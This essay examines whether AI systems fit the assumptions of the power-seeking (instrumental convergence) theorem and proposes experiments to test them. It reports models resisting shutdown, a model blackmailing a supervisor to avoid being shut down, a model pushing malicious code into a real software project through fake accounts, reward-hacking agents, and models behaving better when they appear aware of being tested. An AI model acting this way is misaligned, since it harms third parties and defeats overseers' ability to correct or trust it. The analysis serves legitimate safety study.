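A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after learning that it would be wiped. But a model that only wanted the problems solved could accept a better replacement, just as a chess robot that only wanted good chess to exist could accept a better player. The follow-up is evidence against survival as a final goal, but it leaves open whether the models treated survival as a means. They may have resisted shutdown because they thought the user wanted the list finished above all, then stopped resisting when they understood the request. In that case, the common structure could be present in a harmless form, in an agent whose goal is to follow instructions.

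To test for the common structure, experimenters could keep the instructions the same and vary how much staying on would help the model complete its task. In one version the remaining problems would still need solving, and in another the model would learn that someone had already solved them. A model that resists shutdown for the sake of the task should resist less in the second version, while one that resists out of habit or imitation should resist about as much in both.

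Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This fits Omohundro's prediction, but a model that had learned from many thrillers could continue the scenario in the same way without having any goal that the shutdown would interfere with.

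### Are their goals close to random?

The second part of the robust theorem assumes a symmetric goal distribution, but training is meant to make some goals much more likely than others. Thorstad argues that if an agent has a reasonable capacity for moral learning, some rearrangements of its values could not easily have occurred. The usual reply is that training often produces goals nobody intended.

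In one example Thorstad discusses, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer tomato plants that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Researchers rewarded another agent for raising the top of a red block, to teach it to stack that block on a blue one, and it learned to stand the red block on end. A third agent learned to open chests with keys and later, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests.

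Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but thinks systems with more understanding are less prone to them. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the moral objection, but weaker evidence of what it would do while working on a difficult task.

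Neither side's examples look like random goals. If the third agent's goal had been drawn from a symmetric distribution, it would have been as likely to avoid keys as to collect them. Its actual goal was close to what its training had rewarded. Whether unintended goals lead to power-seeking therefore depends on which goals are close to the intended one, and we can learn little about that by counting conceivable goals.

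The key collector suggests another route to power-seeking. Keys were useful during its training, and it seems to have come to want them for their own sake. AI systems trained on tasks where money, access or running time are useful might come to value those things in the same way, and would then seek them even when they had no further use for them. This would look like instrumental convergence, but the systems would be seeking these things as final goals.

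### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test that asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. According to AISI (2026), in the most severe case the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

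Control over other people's software would help with many goals, so this behaviour resembles what the derivations predict. But the testers had given all the models their goals, and SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI attributed the behaviour to persistent pursuit of the assigned objective. To show convergence, we would need to see agents with very different goals seek the same kind of control.

How much the set-up contributed is also disputed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, and that AISI wasn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. According to Cyber Daily, the testers had also misconfigured the tasks, leaving no apparent solution, and AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

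That mistake doesn't rule out the common structure, because an agent that seeks options for the sake of its task should want them most when it has no other way to succeed. Suppose an agent has to prepare an outside route in advance, and the route works 5 percent of the time. If the agent can already solve the task 90 percent of the time, the fallback adds only half a percentage point to its chance of success. If the task has no solution, the route adds 5 points. An agent that treats the preparation as being as bad as losing 1 point would skip it in the first case and do it in the second. Comparing solvable and unsolvable versions of the challenge would therefore be a better test than the incident.

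Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid justifications for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in other companies' models.

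These results weaken Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's answer, because a model can recognize a harm when asked and still cause it while working. They also make it harder to treat the model as having one fixed standard, since its answers and actions suggest different ones. We could dismiss the answers and take the actions to show its real preferences, but we would then need to show that the actions are consistent with one another.

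### Why did newer models behave better?

In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or the models' awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks.

Which assumption the finding bears on depends on what explains it. If better training explains it, developers can shift what their models pursue or refuse to do, which counts against treating the models' goals as random. If awareness of testing explains it, the models might behave worse when they think they aren't being tested. An agent that wanted more options and expected testers to penalize it for seeking them would behave this way, but so would a model that had simply learned to be careful in tests.

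Anthropic's internal audits give some reason to take awareness of testing seriously. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the company found such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

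The improvement isn't universal either. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI says Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both could be true, since a model can improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation.

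### Are extra options cheap?

This assumption has the weakest evidence, because these experiments fixed how hard it was to gain options and did not measure how agents respond when that difficulty changes. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its test conditions as "deliberately permissive", with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, so extra options were unusually easy to gain.

Software can probably gain some options easily, since it can open an account or copy a file much faster than a person can. But each extra step still takes time and computing power, and may attract attention. AISI says it contained the July incident within about an hour and halted related evaluations, which left the agents with fewer options than before. Whether an agent takes such drawbacks into account depends on whether it foresees them. Experimenters could test this by telling agents the chance that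 someone will notice an unauthorized step, then raising that chance until the agents stop.

### What would count against applying the theorem

Experiments can't refute the theorem, but they could show that AI systems don't fit its assumptions. Suppose researchers give an agent 100 tasks in the same environment, where it can obtain extra access that would help with 50 of them. They don't forbid the agent from taking this access, and they vary the wording of the tasks and how much effort the access requires. If the common structure is present, the agent should take the access mainly when it is useful, and less often as the effort rises. Changes in wording that leave the task the same should make little difference.

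If the agent took the access in 40 of the 50 tasks where it helped and 5 of the 50 where it didn't, this would be good evidence for the common structure. If it took the access in 40 tasks of each kind, it might be imitating something or valuing access for its own sake. If it regularly declined useful access that had no drawback, the theorem would predict its behaviour poorly. A defender of the theorem could say that such an agent dislikes taking access, but without independent evidence of this dislike, the theorem would be compatible with any result.

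For the same reason, a clean record in one kind of test is hard to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) found no confirmed research sabotage in four frontier models. This is evidence against applying the theorem to those models only if sabotage would have helped them achieve their goals with little downside, and nobody knows whether it would have.

The assumption of random goals needs a different test that compares many models. Researchers could train 100 models in the same way, with small random differences, and put each in a new situation where it can accept shutdown or continue in one of nine ways. If the models' goals were close to random, about 10 would accept shutdown. If 95 accepted it, or none did, training would be shaping their goals in ways that counting outcomes can't predict.
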